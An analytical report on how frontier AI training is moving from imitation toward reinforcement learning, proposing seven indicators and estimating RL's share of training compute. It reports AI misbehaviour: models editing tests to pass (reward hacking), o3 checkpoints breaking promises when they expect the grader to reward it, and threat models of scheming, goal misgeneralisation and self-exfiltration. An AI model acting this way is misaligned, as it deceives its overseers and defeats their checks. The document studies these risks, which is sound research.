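# Indicators that frontier AI is moving away from imitation learning, and what they imply for misalignment risk

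## Imitation learning, and what leaving it would mean

Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce examples. For the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, the examples are mostly human-written text, which the model learns to reproduce by predicting the next word or piece of a word. Until about 2024, this method and human raters' judgments shaped nearly everything the most advanced ("frontier") models did.

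Misalignment is the tendency of a system to pursue aims that its developers did not intend. Researchers formed many of their beliefs about it by studying models that learned mainly from human text, reasoned in text that a person could read, and did not change after release. Some developers are now loosening these conditions, at different speeds and mostly out of public view. An indicator is a measurable quantity whose changes are evidence about whether the lessons from imitation-trained models still apply.

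### How developers build a frontier model

Composer 2, a coding assistant from the code-editor company Cursor, is a convenient example because *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes most of the steps. Makers of the most advanced models rarely disclose this much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, identifies the lack of public information about development as its main evidence gap on the subject.

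The first and longest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of data. The developer cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model assigns a probability to each token given all the tokens before it. The error, or loss, is

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Suppose a programmer once typed `return a + b`, and the model has read as far as the plus sign. The next token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave `b` a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave `b` only 0.01. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network, to make the token the programmer typed more likely. The loss doesn't depend on whether the code works, so the model also learns to predict bugs that many programmers make.

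Pretraining produces the base model. Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, a model with 1.04 trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and continued its pretraining on data that was mostly code. To test whether this stage affects later training results, the team pretrained three copies of a smaller model for different lengths of time and then put each through the same reinforcement learning. The copies with lower loss before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards after it.

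Post-training is everything after pretraining. Its simplest form is fine-tuning on examples, where the developer shows the model good answers and applies the same loss as in pretraining. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026), a report on a web-research agent, gives the one change to the formula. Each term is multiplied by 1 for the assistant's own tokens and by 0 for the user's instructions and the output of tools, so the model learns to write only the assistant's part. This is still imitation, though another model may have written the examples. Training data that a model has written from scratch or rephrased from human text is called synthetic data.

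In reinforcement learning (RL), the model acts, something scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Unlike in imitation learning, the model writes the text it is trained on, and only the score comes from outside. In the older version, RL from human preferences, people compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to predict their choices. Its predictions serve as the score, so the standard still comes from people. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) notes that under this recipe nearly all the pressure on a model came from data that humans had either generated or evaluated.

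RL with automatically checked answers removes the human judge. It needs an RL environment, which combines a task, a simulated workplace and an automatic scorer so that a model can practise. For a coding environment, *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) lists a task description, a working copy of the software, and two sets of tests. The first set fails before the repair and must pass after it. The second set passes before the repair and must still pass afterwards, which catches repairs that break something else.

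A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. Cursor's system picks a problem, runs a group of rollouts in a simulated editing session, and updates the weights according to how good the solutions were. If two of eight rollouts pass the tests, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the group's average reward is 0.25. Each passing rollout then scores +0.75 and each failing one −0.25, so the update makes every token in the passing rollouts more likely and every token in the failing ones less likely. When all eight pass or all eight fail, every score is zero and the group doesn't contribute to the update. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, discards such groups. The method also takes a lot of computation, since each reward in Rufus-Air's coding stage requires starting an isolated computer and running a test suite after tens or hundreds of actions.

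A scorer measures only what its designers thought to measure. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes edited the tests instead of fixing the code. Cursor's rewards covered correctness, brevity and style, but the model still picked up unintended habits, such as leaving long stretches of its reasoning in code comments. The team added more rewards as it discovered these habits.

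How far can this training carry a model from its base? The usual measure is KL divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$KL(q \parallel p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right]$$

Here $q$ is the trained model and $p$ is the reference. The value is zero if the two are identical. At 1 nat (the unit used with natural logarithms), text from the trained model is typically about 2.7 times as likely under that model as under the reference. Cursor includes a KL term in training to limit how far the model moves from the reference.

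Many researchers think RL mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions its base model could already reach. The Composer team reports that the best of several attempts improved along with the average attempt, which suggests that RL also made new solutions reachable, at least for that model and that number of attempts.

Current models also write out reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. RL usually rewards this text only indirectly, through the final result. Korbak and colleagues attribute how much it reveals to the transformer, the network design behind nearly all frontier models. For each token, information flows upward through a fixed stack of layers, and it can return to the bottom only as a written token, so any sufficiently long sequence of reasoning steps has to pass through the text. A system's opaque serial depth is the longest chain of computation steps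 it can perform without passing through a readable step. A looped transformer has greater opaque serial depth because it passes its internal state through the same layers several times before writing a token. This leaves more room for latent reasoning, which is extended reasoning carried in the model's internal numbers and not written out. Latent reasoning could reduce monitorability, which is how well an observer can predict a model's misbehaviour from what it writes and does.

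In the last step, release, the developer freezes the weights, adds tools, filters and a chat window or editor, and gives every user the same model until the next version. A conversation may fill the model's temporary memory, but it doesn't change the weights. Cursor is an exception because it applies RL to Composer while the product is in use and sends updated versions to its customers.

### From text prediction to the systems of late 2026

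In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 was little more than a text predictor, so users had to phrase a request as the opening of a document that the answer would continue. InstructGPT added fine-tuning on examples and RL from human preferences in early 2022, and ChatGPT brought that method to the public at the end of the year. The term "post-training" came into wider use with GPT-4 in 2023, as Lambert (2026) recounts in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*.

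The larger break from imitation learning came in September 2024 with o1, which OpenAI made by applying RL to its earlier GPT-4o. The gains were greatest in fields such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. In June 2025, Patel and AJ still described spending on RL as generally small compared with spending on pretraining.

OpenAI later published the pretraining loss of its base models over time. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and infers that the company's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The inference is reasonable but rests on one graph, which may not correct for a change in how the models split text into tokens. The loss has been falling again since GPT-5.3,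 so the models are still getting better at imitation.

Cursor described Composer 2 in March 2026 and followed it with Composer 2.5 in May. It built both on the same Kimi checkpoint but used more complex RL environments for Composer 2.5. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), all three large American developers released new flagships within ten days in November, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra. Users of Fable 5.2 cannot turn off its reasoning.

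### Reward-seeking, scheming and goal misgeneralisation

A threat model is a specific account of how an AI system could cause serious harm. In one such account, reward-seeking, the system pursues whatever its training scored highly, including by deceiving people. A reward-seeking coding assistant would write sound code where it expected a careful check and fake the result where it expected the fake to pass. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, this assistant looks exactly like an honest one. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, fine-tuned copies of a model on invented documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewards. They used checkpoints from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. A late checkpoint broke an explicit promise 87% of the time when the documents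 described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%, so the model's behavior had come to depend more on the grader during the run.

Scheming is the threat model in which a system hides its aims and behaves well in order to gain power later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, argues that if good behaviour in training is a route to power, a very wide range of goals would motivate it, while the honest goals that produce the same behaviour are much more specific. He weighs this against the extra reasoning a schemer must do and the chance that training would keep altering its goals anyway. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model, somewhat better than human level and aware of its situation, that developers had made by pretraining and RL from human feedback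 on long real-world tasks. Developers have since been moving away from that recipe. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that developers would probably notice reward-seekers at first, because such systems would grab reward even in tests where doing so might prevent their deployment, whereas a schemer would hold back.

In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that matches the intended one throughout training, then competently pursues it in situations where the two differ. This requires neither deceit nor any thought about graders. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly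 reduced the failure. The reward was correct throughout, which distinguishes the problem from reward hacking, as Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Examples from language models are less clear-cut. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) relays a conjecture that InstructGPT answered questions about committing crimes because it had learned to be more generally helpful than its developers intended.

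### What makes a quantity a useful indicator

A useful indicator must be measurable, vary by degree, and bear on a named assumption behind some belief about safety. Whether a company uses RL at all fails the second condition, because the answer has been yes for years. An example of such a safety assumption is Korbak and colleagues' "externalized reasoning property", the claim that on sufficiently hard tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory and that people can, by default, understand it. Opaque serial depth bears directly on the first half of that claim. Pretraining loss meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because it tracks how well a model imitates and doesn't reflect anything the developer does to the model afterwards.

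The table lists seven quantities that qualify. One concerns world models, which predict how an environment changes over time, often in response to actions. These models can learn from video, whereas a language model learns from text.

| Indicator | Unit | Assumption it bears on | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL's share of training compute | Percent of all training computation | Predicting human text did most to shape the model | Only the developer, unless it publishes the figure |
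| Growth of RL environments | Number of environments, or dollars spent per year | The model has practised on few kinds of scored task | The public in part, through suppliers and the press; the developer in full |
| Model-written training data | Percent of training tokens | People wrote the text that the model imitates | Only the developer, except where it documents its data openly |
| Behavioural drift from the base model | KL divergence, in nats per token | The finished model still behaves much like its base | The public, if both sets of weights are downloadable; otherwise auditors with access |
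| Reasoning outside text | Opaque serial depth, in computation steps | Long reasoning passes through readable text | The public, if the design is published; otherwise auditors with access |
| World models trained on video | Hours of video or interaction | The model's knowledge of the world came through human language | The public sees the products; only the developer knows the data |
| Weight updates after release | Updates per month | The model that auditors tested is the one people use | The developer; the public only where the developer announces updates |

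The last column matters as much as the units, because outsiders often have to take the developer's word. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that the law should require laboratories to report indicators of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and it includes some of the company's own. For example, its agents' estimated success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. Nobody outside the company could have computed that number. Auditors may come to see more, because OpenAI has agreed to some form of embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work within the company, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197*. Even when a figure is published, it may not be in the unit the reader needs. According to The Decoder, Cursor says that 85% of the compute budget for Composer 2.5 went to extra training and RL. If the extra training was continued pretraining,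 as in Composer 2, the figure includes imitation as well as RL and gives only an upper limit on RL's share.

The seven can also change independently. A developer may use most of its compute for RL and still have a model that reasons in readable text, since an ordinary transformer can't carry out long reasoning anywhere else. The o3 checkpoints come close to being an example. RL had made their behavior depend on beliefs about the grader, and on targeted tests, 30–32% of transcripts contained explicit reasoning about the grader. But the checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of transcripts, so the readable text left some of those actions unexplained. Conversely, a company could train a looped transformer only on human text and get a pure imitator with much of its reasoning hidden. RL's share of compute can also fall while the amount of compute used for RL grows, if pretraining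 grows faster.

The indicators can move separately, but they are not independent. Korbak and colleagues warn that scaling up RL on outcomes could push the chain of thought away from readable English, as earlier work with language models suggests. A jump in RL's share is therefore a reason to test readability again, though it does not by itself show that readability has declined.

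## Arguments that imitation shapes which dangers are likely

Whether movement in these indicators signals more misalignment risk depends on what current models have gained from imitation. They may have gained only skill, or also recognisably human motives that a different kind of training would not supply. Measurements have not yet settled which is true, so the case rests largely on argument. Argument can be used to identify which measurements would matter and why, but not to determine how large any effect is.

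### Characters learned from text

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out one account on behalf of Anthropic. They argue that to predict novels, speeches and forum quarrels, a model has to keep track of what the people in them want and believe, so it learns to simulate many real people, fictional characters and fictional machines. In their account, post-training refines one character, the Assistant, which is the one users mostly interact with. They don't claim the idea is original, and they credit earlier writers including the pseudonymous janus, whose 2022 essay *Simulators* distinguished the model from the characters it simulates.

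On this account, training a model to answer x with y should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer. This fits the finding that models fine-tuned to slip security holes into code also began to express a wish to harm people. A programmer who sabotages code unasked is probably malicious in other ways too, whereas a mere coding habit wouldn't spread like that. When other researchers changed the prompts to request insecure code, training on the same code no longer had this effect.

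Models that imitate human text could still be dangerous, because that text includes characters like HAL 9000 as well as kind ones. Marks and colleagues worry that a model might portray an ill-treated Assistant as resentful. When someone gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a thought about its secret goal, the model completed it with making paperclips, a common goal of machines in stories about AI takeover. But such dangers would take familiar forms, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, so auditors would know roughly what to look for. They could also use human examples of these traits in the training text to find the matching patterns inside the model.

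The argument depends mainly on the claim that post-training selects a character instead of building new goal-directed machinery. Marks and colleagues argue that simulated characters can already pursue all kinds of goals, that post-training consists almost entirely of conversations a helpful person could have, and that neural networks tend to reuse what they have already learned. But RL can also produce goal-directed behaviour with no characters to draw on. DeepMind's game-playing programs started from random weights, had no human games to copy, and reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. The evidence on language models is mixed. In one study they struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in their pretraining data, but in another, small models seemed to acquire a new ability to solve hard chess puzzles.

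A middle possibility is that every character is harmless but the model chooses among them in a harmful way. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a lying Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives its users even though Bob is telling the truth, so an auditor looking for a dishonest character would find none.

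One experiment counts against the strictest version of the account, in which a post-trained model still only predicts text. The prompt was a user's message offering Claude Sonnet 4.5 a dice problem if a coin landed heads and a script for poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many such pairs, the base model chose the two outcomes about equally often. The Assistant's preferences therefore affected how the model completed the user's message, although this alone doesn't show whether the preferences belong to a character or to the model as a whole.

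The account is hard to refute because its explanation for errors could cover almost any inhuman behaviour. For example, its proponents attribute a model's error in ranking 9.11 above 9.9 to an author who writes the character badly, and they may be right. They also report that the account did not seem to become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this is an impression they have not measured, and they work at the company that builds the models. They expect "post-training only draws out what is there" to become less true as post-training grows, and they think training on tasks without a human counterpart, such as running hundreds of factories from sensor data, might weaken the account further.

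### Competence from imitation and competence from reward

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI designed like the brain, agrees that current models mostly owe their good behaviour to human text. He expects later systems to lose that benefit. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, asks why an AI produced some particular step of a skilful plan. For a language model, he says, the answer is 99% that a human would have written that step in similar circumstances. For the "brain-like AGI" he expects to replace it, the answer is 99% that the system wanted the plan to succeed, and that its wants came from reward. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI able to invent things and carry through large projects unaided, as people can.)

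Byrnes illustrates the difference with a man named Ahmed queuing for ice cream. Pretraining turns observation directly into behaviour, so a model that reads about people like Ahmed becomes more likely to write what they would say. An onlooker without social instincts learns only that queuing gets you ice cream, and joins the queue only if he already wants some. Most people also want to fit in and be kind, which Byrnes attributes to innate drives. An AI that learned entirely from reward would lack these drives unless someone wrote them into the reward, and he says nobody yet knows how to do that. Without them, it would learn about kindness only as a fact about how people react.

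How solid is the 99%? Byrnes supports it with a partly invented example, the chance that a model produces a correct answer to a hard proof. He supposes that it is $10^{-50}$ with random weights, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after RL from human or AI feedback and 30% after RL with automatically checked answers. If each doubling of the probability counts as one bit, then pretraining and post-training contribute

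$$\log_2\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-50}} \approx 156 \text{ bits} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \log_2\frac{0.3}{10^{-3}} \approx 8 \text{ bits}$$

By Byrnes's own figures, pretraining's share is 95%. But most of those 156 bits go towards getting from random characters to coherent mathematics. Choosing between two equally likely plans, one honest and one deceptive, takes a single bit. Imitation could therefore supply almost all of a model's competence while RL determined what the model used it for. Byrnes says concern should rise if RL grows enough to make his rule of thumb false, but the arithmetic suggests concern could be warranted well before then.

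In Byrnes's account, pretraining leaves current models with a mixture of behaviour that stays nice, behaviour that is nice until there is an opportunity for betrayal, and behaviour that is plainly bad. Human text contains far more of the first kind than the second. RL from human preferences removes most of the plainly bad behaviour, but human raters can't distinguish the other two kinds, so their ratio stays the same. RL with checked answers rewards success by any means, so Byrnes expects it to increase the share of treacherous behaviour. He thinks better RL environments might reduce this effect, but perhaps not to zero. He adds that if language models become AGI, it will probably be because developers have removed the features that make today's models benign.

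Commenters on the essay raised several objections. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubts that a new method would cleanly replace language models. He expects developers to build language models into any method that resembles MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned board and video games through planning and reward. He also expects a weak version of the method to come before a strong one, and thinks many safety techniques would carry over. Another commenter agrees that RL will erode the safety of language models, but points out that adding it in layers gives researchers intermediate systems to practise on. A third notes that Claude 3.7 visibly hacked its rewards and that Claude 4 did so much less after Anthropic had worked on the problem.

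Byrnes replies to the third that developers can fix cheating they can see by adjusting the reward and training again. But if a system waits for an opportunity to cheat, developers have nothing to notice until it acts, and by then the correction may come too late. Until that point, a system that has learned "don't get caught" earns the same reward as one that has learned "don't do it".

Greenblatt's objection is strong against the prediction that imitation will disappear, since developers have little reason to discard an easy source of knowledge. It is less reassuring about misalignment, because a hybrid could take its knowledge from human text and its aims from reward, which Byrnes already fears for language models. Byrnes's argument is weak where it moves from cheating to the scheming he predicts. As evidence that RL makes models worse, he cites users' reports that reasoning models lie and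 cheat more, and he concedes that faulty environments had rewarded some of this. Openly cheating for a score is reward-seeking, and so is the behaviour of the o3 checkpoints that Højmark and colleagues studied. Neither shows scheming, in which a model waits for a chance to betray its developers.

### The case for learning from experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton welcome the change that Byrnes fears. Silver led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, and Sutton won the Turing Award for his work on the method. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that copying people can reproduce many human abilities but is unlikely to surpass them, and that superhuman agents will learn mainly from the results of their own actions. In a talk covered by Physics World, Silver compared today's AI to a student cramming for an exam and the kind he wants to a baby exploring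 a room. The paper dates the start of the new era to AlphaProof, DeepMind's 2024 system for proving theorems, according to Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*

They describe four features of the new agents, and each corresponds to one or more of the indicators:

- The agents learn over long streams of experience instead of short exchanges, which implies weight updates after release.
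- They act and observe in a digital or physical environment and not only through conversation. That requires more environments to practise in.
- Their rewards come from measured consequences and not from a person's advance judgement of an action, so more of the training is RL.
- They plan and reason about their experience in ways that need not follow human thought. This could mean world models, reasoning outside text, or both.

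The difficulty lies in the rewards. In Go, the rules define winning, which is all anyone wants from the player. Elsewhere, a measurable signal is usually a proxy for the real aim. For example, a fitness agent might measure its user's heart rate, sleep and mood, but maximising any one of these could harm the user, and they will sometimes conflict. Silver and Sutton propose two levels, in which a high-level objective represents what people want and a lower-level reward function selects and combines the measured signals to serve it. This could let a small amount of human guidance steer a large amount of independent learning.

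This is better than a fixed reward, because feedback from people can correct a badly chosen signal. But *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a personal blog post, objects that the paper does not explain which observations should become rewards or which should take priority when two conflict. Byrnes's reply about visible failures applies here too. If the fitness agent ruined its user's sleep, someone would complain and the reward could change, but if it learned to manipulate the user's reports of how he felt, nobody might ever complain. The argument is therefore much stronger as a forecast of where capability will come from than as a reason to think the resulting aims will be good.

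### How much a new method would inherit

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander disputes the inference, made by some critics of present AI, that AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. He arranges the history of AI as a family tree, with neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024. He asks how recent an ancestor AGI will share with today's chatbots. Even if their most recent common ancestor predates the transformer, he thinks AGI will probably still use deep learning.

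To estimate how long a new branch might take, he uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted $t$ years should be expected to last about $t$ more. In its usual form, the chance of a comparable breakthrough within the next $s$ years is

$$P = \frac{s}{s+t}$$

The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally large advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as large as deep learning, which is sixteen years old, it gives a 25% chance within about five years. Alexander regards these waiting times as upper bounds because the number of researchers keeps growing. However, they depend heavily on what counts as a breakthrough. If the reasoning models of 2024 count, $t$ is two and there is a 25% chance within eight months. The rule is a good reason not to assume a long delay, but it can't predict when the next breakthrough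 will come.

Alexander's tree is about timing, and it is little help in predicting which dangers a successor would bring. MuZero and Claude both use deep learning and share an ancestor from 2010, but MuZero never learned to imitate human authors, so it has none of the characters that Marks and colleagues describe. A small step on the tree can also matter a great deal for safety, as the move to reasoning models in 2024 did, even though it kept the transformer and its pretraining. It is more useful to know whether a successor still learns to write by copying people and how much training follows, which can't be determined from its architecture alone.

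He also argues that laboratories have little reason to gamble on a new method while larger language models keep improving. If improvement stops, he expects a few months of confusion while the laboratories try ideas they already have, followed by progress at the old pace. If he is right, gradual movement in the indicators would not rule out a sudden change.

### Where the predictions part

Byrnes makes the connection to particular dangers himself. For the others, the last column of the table is an inference from their arguments.

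| View | What the indicators should show | Threat models it makes likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Persona selection (Marks and colleagues) | RL can grow while behaviour stays recognisably human. Large drift from the base model appears mainly after training on tasks no human character performs | Goal misgeneralisation, when bad examples imply a bad character; scheming by a character with human-like grievances |
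| Competence from reward (Byrnes) | RL's share, drift and weight updates after release rise together as language models approach AGI; a successor may use no imitation at all | Scheming above all, along with reward hacking |
| Learning from experience (Silver and Sutton) | Environments, weight updates and world models grow, and human text loses importance | Reward-seeking, wherever the measured signal is a poor stand-in for the aim |
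| Shared ancestry (Alexander) | Gradual change while scaling works, then possibly a jump | None in particular, but less time to prepare for any of them |

Weight updates after release can correct some goal misgeneralisation. Byrnes points out that a system which keeps learning receives a reward for each new thing it does, so it soon corrects ordinary mistakes in unfamiliar situations. The exceptions are actions that nobody can undo, such as copying itself out of its developer's control, and situations the system deliberately avoids to keep its present goals. But continual learning also keeps changing the system, so good intentions at the time of an audit may not last.

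RL's share of compute isn't enough to decide between the persona account and Byrnes's. Byrnes notes that RL uses most of its computation to generate attempts and relatively little to change weights, so a model could stay close to its base model even if RL's share were large. A better test would be to reward a model for cheating on programming tasks and then talk to it about something else. If the Assistant is a character, the cheating should spread to unscored conversations, and the model might become spiteful or start lying about itself. If reward has built the behaviour, the model should cheat where it expects cheating to be rewarded and remain pleasant elsewhere. The second result would be harder to detect, and finding it more often as RL runs grew longer would be evidence that the persona account was becoming less accurate.

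## Compute disclosures: reinforcement learning's share of training

RL's share of training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into a model) is the simplest of the seven indicators to state, because it is a single percentage. Developers seldom publish it, but outsiders can estimate it from a few numbers. Two careful estimates for the same model can differ by a factor of six if one counts calculations and the other counts hours of chip time.

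### Estimating the share

When a token passes through a model, the hardware does about one multiplication and one addition for each weight, or two operations. Learning from the token takes about four more, because the training algorithm has to work backwards through the network to find how each weight contributed to the error. Pretraining therefore costs about six operations per weight per token. RL costs about eight, two to generate the token during a rollout and six to train on it afterwards:

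$$C_{\text{pre}} \approx 6ND \qquad\qquad C_{\text{RL}} \approx 8NG$$

Here $D$ is the number of pretraining tokens and $G$ the number of tokens the model generates in RL. $N$ is the number of active weights, since many large models use only some of their weights for any one token.

Pretraining a model with 40 billion active weights on 20 trillion tokens takes $4.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations. If its developer then runs RL on one million tasks, with 16 rollouts per task and 20,000 tokens per rollout, the model generates 320 billion tokens. This takes about $1.0 \times 10^{23}$ operations, so RL's share of training compute is about 2%. For RL to use as much compute as pretraining, the model would have to generate 15 trillion tokens, 47 times as many.

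The number of weights cancels out of the share, which simplifies to

$$\text{RL's share} = \frac{4G}{3D + 4G}$$

An outsider therefore needs only the two token counts. Developers of open models often publish $D$, but $G$ is harder to find, and a count of tasks is a poor substitute for it. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub. With 16 rollouts per task and 20,000 tokens per rollout, one pass would generate only about 8 billion tokens. The actual total depends on how many passes DeepSeek made, how long the rollouts were, and what other tasks it used.

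Rollout length matters most, because it can grow enormously without any new tasks. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord guesses that OpenAI's o3 needed about a million output tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour and a half. Rollouts that long would raise RL's share from 2% to 52% for the million tasks in the example. Discarding rollouts lowers RL's share. If a developer throws out half of them because every attempt in the group passed or every attempt failed, the average compute drops from eight operations to five.

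Counting chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) instead of operations raises RL's share, because chips sit idle for more of the time during RL. A model writes its rollouts one token at a time, which keeps a chip less busy than reading a whole document at once. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an article for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that pretraining achieves 15–35% of a chip's maximum speed. For RL, they give two ranges, 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. The table applies the geometric midpoint of each range to the worked example.

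| Assumed speed during RL | RL's share of operations | RL's share of chip-hours | Generated tokens needed for equal chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of maximum (main text) | 2% | 5% | 6.5 trillion |
| 3.2% of maximum (appendix) | 2% | 13% | 2.1 trillion |

A claim that RL "matched" pretraining means little unless it specifies whether compute was measured in chip-hours, which are closer to what the developer pays, or in operations, which are closer to how much calculation shaped the weights. If the developer was counting chip-hours, RL would account for about 30% of the operations under the main-text range and 12% under the appendix range.

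### What developers have disclosed

DeepSeek's figures are the most exact. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer documents, and 5,000 for all post-training, so post-training was 0.2% of the total. DeepSeek then used 100,000 chip-hours on RL for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts this RL run at 3.75% of pretraining, which agrees with the V3 figures. The share would be between 0.5% and 1.6% if converted to operations with the midpoints above.

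OpenAI has disclosed growth in its RL compute but not the amount. Khatri and colleagues cite the company as reporting a more than tenfold increase from o1 to o3. In his October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord notes that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis when it published o1's training curve. For illustration, he supposes that RL used 1% as much compute as pretraining for o1 and 10% as much for o3. He also describes a chart from xAI's July 2025 launch video for Grok 4, which suggested that RL compute had caught up with pretraining compute. He thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not reached that point but were probably close.

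Industry analysts Kourabi and Patel gave much lower estimates for some developers. In January 2026 they estimated that Alibaba's Qwen team was using about 5% as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, and that Google had probably used less than 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro by its launch. They thought Google had increased post-training compute for Gemini 3 but still used less than other laboratories. They don't show how they arrived at these figures.

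The highest share reported on a developer's own page comes from Cursor, which started with another company's model. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that Cursor scaled RL twentyfold on the pretrained model it had used for Composer 1, and that post-training took more compute than pretraining the base model had. Post-training therefore took more than half of the combined compute, but the page gives no absolute amounts, and a small base model makes that threshold easier to pass. The 85% figure in *Introducing Composer 2.5*, which covers the later model, combines RL with other additional training.

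Meta reports that Muse Spark's success rate on its training tasks grows log-linearly with the number of RL steps, so each doubling of steps adds about the same number of percentage points. When the model was released in April, Fortune (2026) reported Meta's claim that it now needs less than a tenth of the compute to match its earlier Llama 4 Maverick. A saving of that kind in pretraining would raise RL's share even if the amount of RL stayed the same. In August, *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (Willison, 2026) quoted Meta as saying it had "significantly scaled up training compute on coding tasks" for version 1.2.

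The table marks a figure as a disclosure if it comes from the developer's own publication, a report if someone else relays what the developer published, and an estimate if outsiders worked it out.

| Model | Public information on RL's share | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | All post-training was 0.2% of chip-hours | Disclosure, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | RL equal to 3.75% of pretraining | Report, Khatri and colleagues |
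| OpenAI o1 to o3 (2024–25) | RL compute grew more than tenfold | Report, Khatri and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Post-training probably under 5% of pretraining | Estimate, Kourabi and Patel |
| Grok 4 (2025) | RL about equal to pretraining | Report, Ord |
| Qwen (January 2026) | Post-training about 5% of pretraining | Estimate, Kourabi and Patel |
| Composer 1.5 (February 2026) | Post-training greater than pretraining | Disclosure, Cursor |
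| Muse Spark (April 2026) | Steady gains as RL steps multiply | Disclosure, Meta |
| Composer 2.5 (May 2026) | RL and other additional training together 85% | Disclosure, Cursor |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (August 2026) | More compute on coding tasks than before | Report, Willison |

RL's share of training has clearly risen at DeepSeek, OpenAI and Cursor. The figures are hard to compare across developers because some rows cover RL alone, others cover all post-training, and most don't state the unit. On a cautious reading, RL went from well under 1% of training to a few percent at some developers, and to around half or more at a few.

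### Ord's case that RL scales poorly

Whether RL's share keeps rising depends partly on how much capability developers gain from additional RL. Ord argues that they gain very little. His main evidence is OpenAI's two-panel chart of o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition. One panel plots accuracy against the compute used for RL, and the other plots it against inference compute, which the model uses while answering. Each panel covers roughly a hundredfold increase in compute. Over that range, extra inference raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while extra RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is about half as steep, so Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% through RL would take a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

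Ord's readings imply a slightly smaller number. At 33 points per hundredfold increase, gaining 60 points would take a 4,300-fold increase. A second OpenAI chart, which Ord uses as a check, shows o1 and o3 together rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, which implies about a 7,400-fold increase for 60 points. These corrections hardly affect his argument, since an increase in the thousands is still far worse than a hundredfold one.

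Ord then compares RL with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Earlier studies suggest that an equal gain from inference takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, so Ord estimates that the same gain would take 1,000,000 times more RL compute. This estimate is much less reliable than the 10,000 figure because it combines two rules of thumb from different models and tasks, and an error in either one changes the exponent.

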